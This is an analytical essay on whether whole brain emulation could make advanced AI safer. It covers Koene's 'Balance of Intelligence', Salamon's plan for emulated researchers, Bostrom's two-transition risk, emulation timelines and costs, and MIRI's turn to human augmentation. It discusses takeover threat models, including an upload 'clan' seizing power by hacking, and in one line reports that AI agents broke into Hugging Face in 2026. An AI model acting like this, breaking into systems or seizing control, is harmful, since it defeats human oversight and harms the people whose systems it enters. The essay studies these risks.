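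If this is right, Koene is too quick to conclude from the fact of selection that people can only join the contest, when they might instead shape it. The paper also raises a difficulty for his plan that its authors don't discuss. An emulated person with ordinary human freedoms would decide whether to make copies, so a free society of emulations would be feral by this definition. Boudry and Friederich expect highly intelligent agents to direct their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection. That may be true of each agent separately, but Bostrom's uploads could all see where competition was taking them and still be unable to stop, because any one that stopped would fall behind.

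### Whether augmented minds would stay evenly matched

Koene's hypothesis applies to "similarly intelligent" agents, and people today fit partly because they have similar brains. Nobody thinks a thousand times faster than everyone else, and even the most powerful person sleeps, ages and dies. Augmentation could remove all these limits, at different times for different people.

Koene says there is no probable scenario in which a lesser intelligence is guaranteed safety and room to flourish alongside a significantly superior one. According to Boudry and Friederich, humans and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals, and many wild species survive only if people let them. Koene uses this kind of reasoning to warn about AI, but it applies equally to people with unaugmented brains in a world of augmented ones.

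Similar brains haven't always been enough to maintain a balance, either, since the foragers who lost their land were as intelligent as the farmers who took it. A balance also needs roughly equal numbers and technology, or at least time for the weaker side to catch up and find allies. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to scan one another and commit permanently to an alliance. Human coalitions restrain the strong partly because members can change sides, so a coalition that nobody could leave might grow until it became a singleton.

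Present human society is therefore weak evidence that a balance among augmented minds would last. The balance would be more likely to last if each improvement were small and spread quickly. Koene doesn't explain what would make improvements spread, and he had rejected leaks between AI projects as too unreliable to keep those projects evenly matched.

### Who would get the technology

Koene writes that anyone who doesn't become a substrate-independent mind is "effectively choosing not to be as competitive", but a person who can't afford the procedure hasn't made that choice. If only a few thousand people could pay for it, they might treat everyone else the way his experimenter treats the mice, so his plan needs wide access for safety as well as fairness.

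He has since discussed the difficulties of equal access and data ownership in his SingularityNET interview, for about 80 seconds by the Lifeboat Foundation's time stamps. This shows he thinks the issues matter, but not which policies he favours. Ownership already worried him in 2011. The summary of his conversation with Danaylov lists, among the bad outcomes he feared, people losing control of the information that makes up their minds, or having others manipulate it. The stakes would be much higher than with ordinary personal data, because whoever controlled the file of an emulation could alter the person or switch them off.

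The Carboncopies Foundation, which Koene co-founded, is now working on these questions. Its *Ethics Framework* commits it to human dignity, scientific integrity and "global equity", and says that questions such as who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing need answers before the technology matures. The foundation's newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), explains that the project began partly because its members had seen AI developers consider ethics only after releasing their products. It lists equitable access and informed consent "for patients" among the topics. That fits a technology that will probably reach medicine first, but the Balance of Intelligence would also require healthy people to get access before the first users had moved too far ahead.

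## Would brain emulation make advanced AI safer?

People who hope emulation will reduce the danger from AI may mean any of three things. Emulated people might arrive before AGI and help design it safely. They might think fast enough to keep pace with AI and hold their own against it. Or people and AI might merge, so that there would no longer be two sides. One claim can be true without the others. For instance, emulations could design a safe AGI and then fall hopelessly behind it.

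Koene's 2012 chapter defends the second and third claims. He writes that if emulation keeps pace with AI, it can let people benefit from the advance, and he wants humanity to absorb new capabilities as it creates them. He also wanted emulation to come before any superhuman AI, but apparently so that people would already be in the race, rather than because emulations would make good safety researchers.

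He thought this order was feasible. Some people told him that only a superintelligence could work out how to upload anyone. He found relying on one an odd strategy, since nobody knew how to build it and it might not do as people asked. He thought emulation at least had a roadmap, while the picture for AGI was "a bit murkier". He conceded that an emulation would be a kind of AGI, if human intelligence counts as general, and that other kinds "may follow swiftly".

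### Koene's questions in 2019

By March 2019, Koene was treating the question as open. He began the Carboncopies workshop with "FOOM", a hard take-off in which AI crosses some threshold and quickly gets out of control. According to Wiley, he then asked whether emulation would reduce the danger, by helping people keep up, or make it worse. He raised two dangers. A lone bad actor might become the first upload and use the advantage to dominate everyone else. And brain research might provide the missing insight needed to build superintelligent AI, causing a take-off that would otherwise never have happened.

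His first guest was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations that study existential risk. Tallinn doubted that emulation could keep people competitive, and said little could have been done to help horses compete with cars. Koene could reply that emulation replaces the brain's hardware, which is a bigger change than anything a breeder could do for a horse. But an emulation would still have the brain's design, and an AI designed for the job could run on the same computers.

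Koene asked Tallinn whether emulation might itself be the take-off that people feared. Tallinn suggested that there might be an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that aren't quite human. If giving up part of one's humanity brought some advantage, emulation could start a take-off by a route that AGI wouldn't follow. This possibility is awkward for Koene, who expected emulations to improve gradually. Faithful copies may improve that way, but he wants people to alter the copies.

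Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and expected engineered systems to do better. If he is right, a runaway emulation is less of a concern, but emulations are also less likely to keep up with engineered systems.

Koene had recommended merging with our tools seven years before the workshop, but the workshop left the idea vague. He asked there what a direct link between brain and computer would do to each of them, and whether anyone could predict it. *Whole Brain Emulation and AI Safety* (2019), the programme from his organisation, Carboncopies, points out that a typical neuron fires at most about 100 times a second and that human thought relies on processes such as pattern matching, whereas machines execute programs or run artificial neural networks. Its open questions include what a merged mind would look like and why it would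 be safer. A fast connection to a badly designed AI might only give the AI more influence over the person.

On the second danger Koene describes, he and Anders Sandberg of FHI concluded that emulation research wouldn't necessarily produce advances in AI and might not help AI researchers very much. One reason, Wiley adds, is that emulation may depend on copying what neurons do at a low level, which people could do without understanding the algorithms that make a brain intelligent.

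### Four thousand years of lead time

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a MIRI talk prepared with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argues for the first claim. She doesn't expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so emulation leads either to AGI or to some permanent halt in research. She lists four stable outcomes: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion and an uncontrolled one. She thinks passing through a period of emulation probably improves the odds of a good outcome.

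Much of her case is about time. In an arms race, the leader may neglect safety for fear of losing first place. Suppose the leader is four years ahead, which is the lead she gives the United States in building the atomic bomb. If it reaches emulation first, and has enough hardware to run its researchers at 1,000 times human speed, then:

4 calendar years × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years

At 100 times human speed, the lead would still give the emulated researchers 400 years of subjective time. They could spend centuries on safety and finish before their rivals caught up.

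Those years would be better for thinking than for experiments. Ordinary computers wouldn't speed up with the emulations, so a test that ran for a day would seem to the emulations to take almost three years. Salamon counts this as an advantage, because they could keep a closer watch on any experimental AI. But if making AI safe requires training many models and seeing what they do, the lead would be worth much less than 4,000 years of research.

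The same arithmetic undermines Koene's Balance of Intelligence. For emulations running a thousand times faster than humans, a one-month lead amounts to 83 years. If everyone else took a week to notice a threat and agree on a response, the emulations would have 19 years to prepare. They could use that time to develop weapons as easily as to work on safety. Koene's lone bad actor could also be many copies of one upload. Salamon herself warns that such a "clan" might take over, through economic power or by hacking, and then invent a powerful AI.

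She also describes how an organisation might keep its emulations reliable. It could save a person at a moment of peak productivity and restart that version whenever the person began to feel differently. It could also test people repeatedly and put them in carefully designed roles. She compares this to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates might be under observation at any moment, and accepts that moral objections might prevent it. Koene has more reason than most people to object, because he wants emulation to let people take part in the future, and a person whose employer keeps resetting them can hardly do that.

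### Slow computers and secure ones

Salamon's plan works only if hardware is plentiful. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Koene's balance also depends on slow computers. Gradual change is hard to combine with Salamon's plan, because computers fast enough to give someone 4,000 years to work on safety could leave everyone else almost no time to react.

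Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may also be safer, since more people would then be emulated at the start. That would suit Koene too, because a large first generation would be harder for one person to dominate.

Much would depend on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal. A thief could use it to run more copies of himself, for example. They tentatively favour open research and open-source software, but only on the assumption that people can secure the computers running emulations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, so that assumption needs some justification.

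In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thought that developing emulation first would probably reduce the risk when AI came, but that humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. To use invented figures, suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, while emulation carries a 10% risk of its own but cuts the later risk from AI to 12%. The chance of surviving both transitions is 0.9 × 0.88, or about 79%, so the total risk is about 21%, slightly higher than that of going straight to AI. Bostrom thought developing emulation first was attractive only for people who were quite pessimistic about managing AI directly, as Koene was.

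The question hasn't had much attention since. 80,000 Hours says in its career-advice page *Whole brain emulation* that it knows of nobody working full time on whether people should pursue emulation.

### Helping AI by accident

Salamon was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first. It needs better hardware, better brain imaging and better computational neuroscience, and all three would also speed up AI modelled on the brain. Extra money for emulation might therefore bring forward the thing it was supposed to precede. The case that emulation research does more harm than good extends this worry:

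1. Emulating a person means emulating many different parts and processes, some much harder than others.
2. Researchers will therefore be able to reproduce some of the useful ones, perhaps including how neurons learn, long before they can reproduce a whole person.
3. AI developers could use those pieces without the rest, and a project this large and slow is unlikely to keep them secret.
4. A partial emulation doesn't have the human values that were supposed to make a whole one safe.
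5. So the research adds to the danger until it completely succeeds, and it may never do so.

Koene and Sandberg's conclusion is a fair reply if emulation mainly means mapping the brain, because a wiring diagram doesn't show the rules by which its connections change. But Koene has always said that researchers must also find the function each part carries out. To emulate somebody for longer than a few minutes, they would have to find out how the brain learns, which is what an AI developer would most like to know.

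Philip Rubin doubts that anyone can copy a brain without knowing what it is for, which weakens the reply further. Even a chair, he writes, is a seat for a person, shelter from the rain for a mouse, and perhaps something for an elephant to crush. If he is right, researchers will have to understand the brain to copy it, and what they learn will be available to AI developers too.

Some researchers hope to fill gaps in the biological data with machine learning. The resulting emulation could function, but differently from the original person, and this might produce Tallinn's not-quite-human minds by accident.

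How much this matters depends on how much AI still has to learn from brains. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on the LessWrong forum, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. Neuroscience now contributes little to progress in AI, and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. The estimate is rough, but it makes the net-harm argument look much less urgent than it would have in 2012. The more likely problem is that emulation will arrive too late to help.

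### Which will come first

In 2014 Koene told Muehlhauser that the first fruit fly brain emulations were at least 15 to 17 years away, which means 2029 to 2031 at the earliest. He thought somebody might realistically propose the project in five to seven years if methods of recording brain activity improved over the next five years as quickly as wiring maps had over the previous five. He expected the work to take another eight to ten years after that.

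Researchers now have complete wiring diagrams for the fruit fly, but recording of neural activity has lagged behind. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Max Schons led, finds that the effective data rate of recording methods has increased roughly a hundredfold since 2008, but that no method has captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The post announcing it, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, describes a widening gap between the wiring that researchers can map and the activity they can record.

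In December 2025 the Carboncopies Foundation wrote that nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. There are impressive partial models of the fly brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues built one from the fly's wiring diagram, using very simple artificial neurons, and it correctly predicted some of the fly's feeding and movement responses. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used machine learning to reproduce how the fly's visual circuits detect motion. The software company MindStudio's blog post *What Is Brain Emulation?* says that scientists have "uploaded" a fly's brain, referring to work by the start-up Eon Systems. But that model starts from a structural map, and even a perfect map wouldn't show that each simulated neuron responds as the original did.

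The report says a shortage of experimental data is holding the field back, while Carboncopies says the main difficulty has moved from collecting data to building and testing models. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Carboncopies is talking mostly about data on the brain's wiring and agrees that recording a living brain in detail is still hard. Without good recordings, researchers have little to test a model against. Carboncopies is therefore generating artificial brains whose workings it already knows, so that researchers can try their methods on them and check the results.

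Koene's date for the fly could still be right. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons is plausible "potentially within the decade", for a few hundred million dollars or less.

Emulating a human brain is much further off. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing errors. Costs are falling fast, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows them heading towards $1 per neuron by 2030. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even at that price the wiring map alone would cost about $86 billion.

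AI, the "murkier" path, now looks faster than brain emulation. The LessWrong memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and thinks it very unlikely that anyone will have scanned a whole human brain by then.

People who work on emulation anticipated this problem. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) brought thirty researchers together near Oxford to ask whether they could speed up the work enough to affect AI safety. The organisers said this would be possible only if AGI did not arrive very soon, a concerted effort could greatly accelerate emulation, and the acceleration did not create new risks. Koene spoke about saving time by concentrating on system identification and practising on simulated tissue first. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, was far more optimistic. He talked about uploading a human within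 five years, with a scan costing less than $100 million, but nothing since then suggests that the field will meet his date.

An emulation would also have to be affordable. Jacob Cannell argued at the workshop that emulations must cost no more than AGI to be economically viable. The LessWrong memo estimates that running one emulation at ordinary human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 powerful H100 AI chips. If 20,000 is typical, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulated people, with none left for anything else. A thousandfold speed-up would be infeasible at that scale. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with AI designed for mental work, which is Tallinn's point about horses, supported by numerical estimates.

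A superintelligence might build emulations for people afterwards. According to the memo, this would take at least six months and probably over a year, because someone would still have to slice, stain and scan real tissue and test the method on animals. But people would first have to trust the superintelligence, which Koene hoped to avoid.

### MIRI comes round to augmentation

According to the memo, most of the value of early emulation research comes from one unlikely case, in which a worldwide moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature. MIRI now wants such a moratorium. By 2024 its leaders had stopped expecting technical work on alignment to succeed in time, and they turned to campaigning for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have also argued that people should use the time to augment human intelligence until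 someone is clever enough to solve alignment.

This is far from the plan to "just go do it" that Yudkowsky described in 2013, and much closer to Koene's view. MIRI and Koene both now say that nobody knows how to build a friendly superintelligence and that smarter people are a better hope, but they want smarter people for different reasons. MIRI wants them to get alignment right before anyone builds a superintelligence, which is also what Salamon hoped emulations would do. Koene wants augmented people to go on competing and collaborating indefinitely, without an eventual guardian.

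They also disagree about the halt. Koene argued for augmentation partly because he thought nobody could get every AI project to stop. AI is now so far ahead of emulation that his own plan seems to require all those projects to agree to stop.
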